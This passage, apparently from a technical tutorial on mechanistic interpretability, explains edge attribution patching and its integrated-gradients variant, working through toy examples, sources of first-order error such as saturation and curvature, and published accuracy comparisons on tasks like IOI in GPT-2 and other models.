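This still seems to require a separate gradient for every edge. But all edges into v share one gradient, because v's input is their sum. It is the gradient with respect to that input, written ∇ᵥM(x). Substituting it gives the EAP score:

score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM(x).

The dot multiplies the corresponding entries of the two vectors and adds the products over all 768 dimensions and all token positions. With only two dimensions and one position, an output difference of (−2, 1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1) would give −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5. The first factor measures how much u's output differs between the two prompts, and the second measures how sensitive M is to v's input in each direction. An edge's score is near zero if either factor is small, or if u's output changes in directions that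 do not affect M through v.

The gradient must include only the influence that passes through v. Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the residual stream just before v, which only v reads while all other nodes continue to use the original. ∇ᵥM(x) is the gradient with respect to this copy, since the gradient with respect to the original stream would also include the influence of every other later node. An attention head's queries, keys and values are likewise treated as separate inputs, so the gradient at the queries excludes any influence through the head's keys or values. Layer normalisation lies between the stream and the queries, and Nanda's implementation treats its scaling factor as fixed.

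Because the formula is linear, the scores of all edges into v sum to the first-order estimate for replacing v's whole input, as Nanda notes. By the chain rule, the scores of all edges out of u also sum to the first-order estimate for patching u as a node. Exact effects need not add up in either case.

### From the formula to a score for every edge

For each pair of prompts, EAP computes the scores in four steps:

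1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the output of every node.
2. Run the model on the clean input, store the output of every node and compute M.
3. Run one backward pass from M on the clean run, and store the gradient at every node's input.
4. For each edge (u, v), subtract u's clean output from its corrupted output and take the dot product with the gradient at v.

The researcher repeats these steps for every pair in the dataset and averages each edge's scores. Syed and colleagues obtain a circuit by keeping the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

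Step 4 needs no further runs of the model. Nanda observes that multiplying a matrix of output differences by a matrix of gradients can handle all pairs of nodes at once. In GPT-2 small, 157 nodes write to the stream and there are 445 inputs, so the multiplication gives 69,865 numbers. The 32,491 for which u comes before v are the edge scores.

Averaging reduces the influence of any single prompt. Nanda found that one bias term in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the prompt, which is about a third of the total logit difference in Nanda's example. Adding prompts with the names swapped cancels this effect. Averaging also determines what the circuit describes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a whole task, which come from scores aggregated over many inputs.

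In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) needed edge scores for single prompts because they used circuits to edit individual facts in a model. They compared 200 single-prompt circuits that they had found in GPT-2 Large with EAP-IG. The circuits shared far more components than random sets of the same size, but they also differed, and averaging the scores over prompts would hide those differences. If an edge scores −0.3 on half the prompts and +0.3 on the other half, its average is zero even though it matters on every prompt. Averaging the absolute values would give 0.3 but lose the direction of the effect.

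As with the exact effect, a negative score means that the edge supports the preference, and a positive score means that the edge opposes it. The sign convention varies between papers. Hanna and colleagues compute the gradient of a loss equal to −M, which reverses every sign. Nanda patches clean values into a corrupted run and takes the gradient there, so a positive score means that restoring the edge should raise M.

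Syed and colleagues checked the signs on IOI by grouping the edges of the known circuit by the head they start from. Edges from the Name Mover Heads, which write the correct name, had a mean score of −0.09, and edges from the Negative Name Mover Heads had a mean of +0.31. Both signs agree with what these heads do. Edges from heads that act earlier in the circuit had means close to zero, but their individual scores were both positive and negative. For the Duplicate Token Heads, the mean was 0.0001 and the standard deviation was 0.058. This mean is near zero because positive and negative scores cancel, so it does not show that the individual edges are unimportant.

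The edge scores can also show which of a head's inputs matter. In Nanda's preliminary results on IOI, which used patching from clean to corrupted, the S-Inhibition Head in layer 8 received most of its relevant signal through its values. The signal came from a Duplicate Token Head and two induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The S-Inhibition Head then affected the Name Movers through their queries. This matches the account Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Nanda also found an unexpected connection from the Name Mover in layer 9 to the queries of later heads, including the Negative Name Movers. This connection may help the later heads compensate when the Name Mover fails, but Nanda did not test this.

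### A toy example with two edges

A small example shows how the exact effect and the estimate can differ. Two edges carry single numbers, a and b, and the metric is

M = min(a + b, 1).

M rises with the sum a + b until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. On the clean input, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so the sum is 2 and M = 1. On the corrupted input, both edges carry 0.

Patching a alone leaves a sum of 0.5, so M falls from 1 to 0.5 and the exact effect of a is −0.5. Patching b alone leaves a sum of 1.5. M stays at 1, so the exact effect of b is 0. Patching both lowers M to 0, a change of −1.

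EAP uses the gradient at the clean input, where the sum is 2. M stops rising well below that sum, so a small change in either number does not affect M, although a larger one would. This is called saturation. Both gradients are therefore 0, and the EAP scores are (0 − 1.5) × 0 = 0 for a and (0 − 0.5) × 0 = 0 for b.

Now suppose the clean values are a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. Their sum is 0.9, which is below the limit, so both gradients are 1. The EAP scores are −0.6 and −0.3, which equal the exact effects because M is linear between the clean and corrupted values.

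| Clean values | M | Exact effect of a | Exact effect of b | Effect of patching both | EAP scores of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 and 0 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 and −0.3 |

In the saturated case, the estimate of 0 for a is wrong, since the exact effect is −0.5. The estimate of 0 for b is correct, but b still matters because, without a, it alone keeps M at 0.5. A more accurate gradient method could fix a's score, but a perfect estimate for b would still be 0. The individual exact effects add up to only −0.5, half the change in M when both edges change. If a and b were the only two edges leaving a node, patching that node would change M by −1, but neither the exact edge effects nor their estimates would add up to −1.

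Patching in the other direction gives different numbers. At the corrupted input, the sum is 0 and both gradients are 1, so the estimated effects are +1.5 for restoring a and +0.5 for restoring b. The estimate for b is exact, but the estimate for a is too large, because M cannot exceed 1 and restoring a raises it by only 1.

In this example too, ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose it compares the fall in M, instead of the rise in KL divergence, with a threshold of τ = 0.6. If it tests b first, it removes b without lowering M, and then keeps a because removing a would now lower M by 1. If it tests a first, it removes a because the fall of 0.5 is below the threshold, then removes b for the same reason, leaving an empty circuit. With τ = 0.1, both orders keep a and remove b.

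### Formulas that leave out the corrupted value

Some recent papers describe EAP as the product of an edge's activation and its gradient. Zhao and colleagues give the formula

score = zᵤ · ∇ᵥM(x),

with a loss in place of M. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the same description in words and state that EAP needs a single forward pass and a single backward pass. The formula contains no corrupted output, which explains why the count omits the second forward pass.

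Up to sign, this product equals the EAP formula with z′ᵤ = 0. It therefore estimates the effect of replacing u's output with zero, not with its value on a matched prompt. Nanda similarly describes a related score for attention patterns, the product of a pattern and its gradient, as a linear approximation to zero ablation.

The toy example would not reveal the mistake, because its corrupted values are zero. But if an edge carries 5.3 on the clean input and 5.0 on the corrupted one, with a gradient of 1, its EAP score is −0.3. Activation times gradient gives 5.3, of which 5.0 comes from a signal that is the same on both prompts. On IOI, that signal might indicate only that the next word should be a name. Activation times gradient would then rank the edge highly even though it has little effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John".

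Zero ablation is a valid intervention, and the product requires no corrupted prompt, but its scores are not comparable with EAP scores. The omission does not affect Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, because they used EAP-IG and wrote its formula with the difference between clean and corrupted activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the first-order formula with the full difference, summed over token positions, but it scores whole components rather than edges.

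### Recovering circuits that people had found by hand

In 2023, Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP could recover the circuits that other researchers had already published for three tasks. Two of the tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, use GPT-2 small. The third, Docstring, uses a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. Its prompt is a Python function followed by the start of the function's documentation, which describes the arguments in order. The model must supply the name of the next argument.

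The researchers treated the published circuits as the right answer. An edge was positive if it belonged to the circuit and negative if it did not. For EAP, they varied the number of edges kept, k. ACDC gives a circuit and not a ranking, so its results came from runs with different values of τ. Each setting yields two rates:

true-positive rate = circuit edges kept / all circuit edges

false-positive rate = other edges kept / all other edges.

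A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a method that ranks every circuit edge above every non-circuit edge, and about 0.5 for random scores.

The comparison tested ACDC with KL divergence and with the task's own metric, such as the logit difference, while EAP used the task metric. EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on Docstring. Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP was better on average across the three tasks, but their title, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, is broader than these mixed results support.

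The distribution of scores is consistent with the split between edges in the circuit and the rest. On IOI, the standard deviation was 0.140 for edges in the circuit and 0.008 for the others, a ratio of about 17. Only six edges outside the circuit scored below −0.25 or above 0.25. The ratio was about 12 on Greater-Than but about 4 on Docstring, where many edges outside the circuit also had large scores.

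A method with a high AUC can still include many wrong edges in a circuit, because circuit edges are rare. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit found by hand, about 3% of the graph. A method that kept all 1,041 and had a false-positive rate of 3% would also keep about 940 other edges, so nearly half of the edges it kept would be wrong.

The reference circuits are imperfect too. Conmy and colleagues expect them to include unnecessary edges and lack important ones, since the people who found them often reported that their understanding was incomplete. For IOI, Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues specified a circuit of edges but evaluated it by ablating nodes. When a circuit disagrees with the reference, the mistake may therefore be in the reference. Hanna and colleagues later compared circuits by how well they preserved the model's behaviour, and found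 that agreement with the reference does not guarantee that a circuit works.

ACDC was also not clearly the strongest method available for comparison. In Conmy and colleagues' tests, it had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than. But Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, note that its AUC over all tasks was 0.596, against 0.692 for subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts of the model to keep. Unlike ACDC, however, subnetwork probing appeared to find working circuits even in networks with scrambled attention weights, which should be unable to do the task. Syed and colleagues compared EAP only with ACDC and, on Docstring, with exact edge patching.

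Exact edge patching ranks edges in the same way as EAP but uses their exact effects. At the time, it took too much compute for Syed and colleagues to run on GPT-2 small. The IOI and Greater-Than results therefore compare two whole procedures that differ in their metric, in how they select edges, and in whether they use gradients, so they do not isolate how much accuracy the approximation loses. On Docstring, where the researchers could compare individual scores, the estimates matched the exact effects only loosely.

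Syed and colleagues also combined EAP with ACDC on Docstring, using EAP to remove low-scoring edges and then running ACDC on the remaining graph. This recovered the circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommend it for future work. ACDC can remove edges that EAP scored too high, but it never tests the edges that EAP removed. In the saturated toy example, any positive cut-off on the EAP scores would remove both a and b before ACDC began. Nanda regards such missed edges as the more serious error for an exploratory method, because a researcher can check a list of high-scoring edges with exact patching, but that list would not include an important edge with a score near zero.

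## Where the first-order estimate goes wrong

An EAP score equals the edge's exact effect only if M changes at a constant rate as the edge's signal moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact effects on the Docstring model and found that the scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact effects.

The best-fitting line for predicting exact effects from EAP's estimates had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues inferred that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The fit supports only the weaker conclusion that the estimates and exact effects agree poorly. In ordinary linear regression, this slope multiplied by the slope for predicting estimates from exact effects equals R², which is about 0.27 here. The second slope is therefore about 0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51, which by the same reasoning would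 mean that EAP makes effects look about half as large as they are. Both slopes are low because of the poor agreement, and the two sets of numbers have almost the same overall spread.

Some individual edges had large overestimates. For one of them, Syed and colleagues moved the signal gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the logit difference at each step. Corrupting this edge raised the logit difference slightly. The curve was concave and rose fastest at the start, so a straight line with the initial slope ended too high. Two other outliers, both edges from the embeddings, had curves of the same shape. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the rest of the model. The Docstring model is smaller and simpler than GPT-2 small, so these numbers may not carry over.

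### Saturation

In the saturated toy example, EAP makes the opposite error. Corrupting *a* lowers *M* by 0.5, but the EAP score for *a* is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-variable function of the same shape.

Transformers have a similar flat region in their attention heads. A head computes a score for each token it can attend to, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes only one token's score, that token's weight s follows an S-shaped curve with slope s(1 − s), which is close to zero when s is near 0 or 1. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.999 and a patch lowers that token's score by 10. The weight falls to 0.043, a drop of 0.96, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.01. The same problem affects tokens that start with little attention. As *Whose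 Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for large effects that the gradient estimate had missed in Pythia-12B. They scored nodes rather than edges, and treated each head's queries, keys, values and output as separate nodes. Many of the pronounced misses were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially. The effect of an edge into a head's queries or keys also passes through the softmax that computes the attention weights. Saturation could therefore hide the edge from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover's queries, which is central to IOI.

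### Cancellation

An edge's exact effect combines all routes from the node it enters to the logits. When those routes have opposing effects, a modest error on one route can produce a very large relative error in the total. Suppose corrupting an edge lowers M by 1.0 through that node's direct contribution to the logits and raises M by 0.9 through later heads, for an exact effect of −0.1. If the estimate is right for the direct route but 10% too high for the route through later heads, the score is −1.0 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true effect. If it is 20% too high, the score is +0.08, which has the wrong sign.

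Kramár and colleagues found signs of cancellation between direct and indirect effects among MLP neurons in Pythia-12B. They divided each neuron's direct effect on the output by its total effect, so a ratio far above 1 means that the indirect routes cancel most of the direct one. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Two of the three worst misses they examined had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so this form of cancellation cannot explain it. Cancellation also depended on the pair of prompts, so it was less of a problem when they averaged over many pairs.

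Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a cancellation within a single attention head. Write cⱼ for the attention score of token j, sⱼ for its weight, and gⱼ for the rate at which M changes with that weight. The gradient with respect to the score is

∂M/∂cⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, while a third has a weight of 0 and a value of 0. Raising the first token's score moves weight to it from the second. Their values are equal, so the gain and loss cancel and the gradient is zero.

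Here the estimate of zero matches the exact effect. If a patch lowers only the first score, attention shifts to the second token and the head's output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if both scores drop. The same applies to edge b in the toy example.

### Curvature

The estimate can also fail where M is neither flat nor a sum of opposing effects. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which may both depend on the same earlier output. In Edin and colleagues' example, that output is a single number X = 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X, so the product is 20X² = 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient at X = 3 is 40 × 3 = 120, so the estimated fall is 3 × 120 = 360. When X changes from 0 to 3, the product rises by 180, but the estimated change is zero because the gradient at X = 0 is zero.

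EAP treats a head's queries and keys as separate inputs, so one edge cannot enter both. But the node at the end of the edge may feed both the queries and the keys of a later head, where the same overcounting can occur.

The shape of the curve between the clean and corrupted values determines whether EAP overstates or understates a change. A concave curve lies below its tangent at the starting point, which EAP uses for its estimate. EAP therefore overstates a rise, as with the Docstring outliers, and understates a fall, as in the saturated toy example. A convex curve has the reverse effect, which is why EAP's estimate of the fall in 20X² is twice the actual fall.

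### Why KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero

Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence for ACDC, but EAP cannot use the divergence from the clean output, D(P_clean ‖ P), where P is the output of the patched run. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, when P equals P_clean, as it does on the clean run. Its first derivatives there are all zero, so EAP would estimate zero effect for every edge.

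The derivative with respect to each token's logit shows this directly:

∂D/∂ℓ(t) = P(t) − P_clean(t).

EAP takes its gradient on the clean run, where P = P_clean and the right-hand side is zero for every token. The backward pass then starts from zeros and can only produce zeros. All 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small get a score of exactly zero, whatever their effects. Suppose the clean model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and patching an edge changes them to 50% each. The exact effect is

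0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19,

and the EAP score is 0. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference to avoid this problem.

Unlike a saturated metric, the divergence does respond to small changes, but only at second order. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes the divergence's second derivatives on the unperturbed run in terms of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the output distribution changes. EAP-IG can use KL divergence, as Hanna and colleagues point out, because the gradient is not generally zero at points other than the clean input. The directional metric that Cheng and colleagues used for steering also avoids the problem, because it includes the divergence from the unsteered output, which is not at its minimum on the steered run.

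### The error as a second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the size of the error in general. Their accuracy tests, published in June 2026, concern attention heads, neurons and other components, not edges. Write δ for the difference between a component's corrupted and clean activations, Δ for the exact effect of the patch and Δ̂ for its first-order estimate. The next term of the Taylor expansion gives

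Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, and δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ and L₃ is an upper bound on how fast H changes between the original and patched activations. Doubling δ multiplies the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. The same algebra applies to an edge (u, v), with δ = z′ᵤ − zᵤ and the second derivatives taken at v's input.

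Zhang and Wang use the quadratic term to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|),

the size of the omitted term relative to the estimate. A low score means a reliable estimate, and a score near 1 means the omitted term is as large as the estimate itself. For 20X², R is 180/360 = 0.5, and the error is indeed half the estimate.

The score was only moderately accurate on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score worked much better when the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects was excluded. Its AUC for detecting unreliable estimates was then above 0.97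 in every model tested.

### Does the error start in the component or after it?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the patched component's own non-linearity. They studied MLP neurons, each of which applies an activation function f to its input z. They compared the curvature of f, f″(z), which is easy to compute, with the second derivative of M with respect to z, which covers both the neuron and all later computation. Across three model families, the second derivative of M was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using f″(z) to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

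So f″(z) is useless as a guide to the error, but the activation function may still cause much of it. If m = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M″(m) · f′(z)² + M′(m) · f″(z).

In this formula, the neuron's own curvature, f″(z), is multiplied by M′(m), the sensitivity of M to the neuron's output. Because M′(m) differs from neuron to neuron, f″(z) alone doesn't determine the size of this term.

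Other measurements by Zhang and Wang suggest that most of the error for neurons arises in the activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when patching before the activation function and 4.3% when patching after it. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% before and 6.2% after. Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a neuron before or after its activation function is the same intervention, but the estimate is better afterwards because it no longer has to approximate that function.

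This matters for edges because their signals enter a node at its input. For an edge into an MLP layer, EAP has to approximate all the activation functions in that layer as well as everything after it, and for an edge into a head's queries or keys, it has to approximate that head's softmax. Zhang and Wang patched heads at their outputs, after the softmax, and found median errors of only 4% to 7%. Errors are probably larger for edges into queries and keys.

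### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the quadratic term:

corrected estimate = Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The full Hessian for a 768-dimensional input has nearly 590,000 entries at a single token position. The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which a program can compute without building H:

1. Run the model on the clean input and compute the gradient g of M with a backward pass, keeping the record of that computation.
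2. Take the dot product g · δ. This is the first-order estimate, a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number, treating δ as fixed. The result is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of δ and Hδ, halve it and add it to the first-order estimate.

This works well if the quadratic term accounts for most of the error. For larger patches, the multi-step version divides the change into K equal parts and recomputes both derivatives at the start of each part. With z for the clean activation and zₖ = z + (k − 1)δ/K, the estimate is

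Σₖ [∇M(zₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(zₖ)δ / (2K²)], for k = 1 to K.

Using K steps makes the limit on the remainder K² times smaller, so five steps make it 25 times smaller. The table shows the results of both versions on the toy example and the small cases above, with one more attention weight added.

| Case | Exact change | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a + b, 1), a falls from 1.5 to 0, b = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
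| Attention weight of 0.999, score falls by 10 | −0.96 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.99 |
| Attention weight of 0.9, score falls by 10 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −4.50 | −0.94 |
| 20X², X falls from 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 | −180 |

One step cannot improve the estimate in the toy example because the clean sum is 2, well inside the flat region, where the first and second derivatives are both zero. The reliability score becomes 0/0. Zhang and Wang treat any estimate of exactly zero as unreliable, so their procedure would flag edge a but then add a correction of zero. Five steps give a better estimate because the last one starts at a = 0.3, where the sum is 0.8 and M is no longer flat.

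Real networks are usually smooth, so their derivatives seldom vanish completely, but the attention weight of 0.999 shows that a very small derivative can have much the same effect. Its reliability score of about 5 is a clear warning, yet one step recovers only 6% of the true change. With a starting weight of 0.9, the first-order estimate happens to be right, and one step makes it far worse by predicting a fall of 4.5, which is impossible. The correction assumes that the curvature at the start continues along the whole path, but the true curve soon bends the other way.

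### Errors by model and task

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Task | Model | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
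| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Greater-Than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
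| Factual recall | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

One correction step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on IOI, where the error rose from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for a single quadratic approximation, as with the attention weight of 0.9. Five steps brought the error down to 18%, slightly below the uncorrected 22%.

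The estimates for factual recall remained inaccurate in every model. Enough steps would in principle recover the exact effect, so errors of 32% to 64% after five steps suggest that the curvature changes sharply along the path or that the estimates differ from the measurements for some other reason. The corrupted prompts for factual recall and Greater-Than replaced one early token with a random one, whereas those for IOI swapped names in a controlled way, so the difference between tasks may be partly due to how the prompts were corrupted.

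Zhang and Wang used the log-probability of the correct token as M, rather than the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that log-probability can saturate, but the choice made little difference in a check on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, where the first-order error was 40.9% for log-probability and 38.9% for the logit difference.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the exact effect of head 11 in layer 4 was 0.765, but the estimate was only 0.174, too small by a factor of 4.4. As a result, the head ranked 27th instead of 7th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 had flagged the head but understated the error, which was 3.4 times the estimate. The error left after including the quadratic term was larger than the quadratic term itself.

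Correcting such cases had little effect on the overall ranking. Kendall's rank correlation with the exact effects, which is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. Agreement on the top 20 heads rose from 95% to 100%. The correction therefore matters most for components near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit.

### Small and large patches

The approximation tends to be better for small parts of a model than for large ones. Zhang and Wang also patched features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split the residual stream into thousands of directions. For these features in GPT-2 small on IOI, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 for the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large on the same task.

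The estimate's accuracy also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimated and exact effects of layers in two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. Good agreement in one model is therefore weak evidence of good agreement in another.

Large errors may also be confined to a few components. In a GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error tended to recur across prompts. Averaging over more prompts does not remove such recurring errors. These results all concern nodes, but an edge from the embedding or an MLP layer carries that node's entire output, so the same problem may well affect the edge's score. Syed and colleagues' additional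 outliers on Docstring, which all started from the embeddings, fit this pattern.

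## Averaging gradients between the two inputs

EAP misses the effect of a saturated edge because it measures the slope of M only at the clean input, where M may be flat. If M differs between the clean and corrupted inputs, it must slope somewhere between them. Hanna and colleagues therefore replaced the single gradient with an average of gradients taken between the two inputs. They called the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They adapted the averaging from integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to explain a network's output in terms of its input.

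### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients divides a network's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. It compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information. For an image, the baseline can be all black, and for text, it can be a set of embeddings filled with zeros. If F is the output and xᵢ is one input feature, that feature receives

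IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 until x = 2. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, but the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the total change in F.

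With many features, the attributions always add up to the total change in the output:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

This property is called completeness. It follows from the chain rule. As α increases, F changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains completeness as accounting for the whole change in F, with each attribution being one feature's portion.

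Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided. The proof also works for a curved path if each gradient is multiplied by the path's rate of change at that point, and different paths can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results still depend on assumptions, because they fix the class of attributions and the path in advance.

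The function min(x₁, x₂) shows how much these assumptions can matter. When the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the function rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line between the two inputs. The Shapley–Shubik method, also from economics, changes one feature at a time and averages over the possible orders, so each feature gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective.

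In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear. By completeness, the attributions should add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′). If they do not, the calculation needs more points.

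### The EAP-IG formula

Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP has almost the same form as an older method for scoring input tokens, which multiplies the difference between a token's embedding and a baseline embedding by the gradient at the input. Integrated gradients had already improved on that method, so they made the same change to EAP. Write E for the sequence of token embeddings of the clean prompt and E′ for that of the corrupted prompt. In the notation used for EAP, the new score is

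score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(E′ + (k/m)(E − E′)), for k = 1 to m.

The difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs is the same as in EAP. Only the gradient at v has changed. For each pair of prompts, the calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its embeddings and the output of every node.
2. Do the same for the clean prompt.
3. For each k from 1 to m, blend the two sets of embeddings so that a fraction k/m comes from the clean prompt. Run the model on the blend, then run a backward pass from M and store the gradient at every node's input.
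4. Average the m gradients at each input.
5. For every edge (u, v), take the dot product of z′ᵤ − zᵤ with the average gradient at v.

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. The last blend is the clean prompt, so EAP's gradient is one of the five in the average. With m = 1, it is the only gradient, and EAP-IG reduces to EAP.

If the corrupted IOI sentence replaces the second "John" with "Sally", the five runs differ only in the embedding at that position. The first run uses a mix of one-fifth the "John" vector and four-fifths the "Sally" vector. No word has this embedding, so the blending must happen after the tokens are converted to vectors. The model then computes all its other internal values from the blend as usual.

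These intermediate inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training, and EAP-IG takes most of its gradients at them. Syed and colleagues had suspected such blends of causing some of EAP's largest errors on Docstring. A comparison with a method that uses no blends gives some evidence on whether they harm EAP-IG's results.

### The toy example again

In the saturated toy example, M = min(a + b, 1), with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 on the clean input and both at 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose both numbers move evenly between these values as the inputs are blended. Their sum is then 2α. M has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path, until the sum reaches 1, and a slope of 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, which gives

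score of a = (0 − 1.5) × 0.5 = −0.75

score of b = (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25.

EAP gave both edges a score of 0. Under the new scores, both edges support the preference, a more strongly than b. The scores add up to −1, the effect of corrupting both edges together. But the exact effect of corrupting one edge alone is −0.5 for a and 0 for b, so both scores are too large in magnitude by 0.25.

More steps cannot remove this error, because −0.75 and −0.25 already come from the exact integral. The exact effect of a comes from a run in which b keeps its clean value, whereas EAP-IG moves both numbers at once and divides their joint effect between them. The score of −0.25 for b is wrong as an estimate of its exact effect, which is 0, but it may be more useful for deciding which edges belong in a circuit, since b alone keeps M at 0.5 when a is corrupted.

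### Step rules

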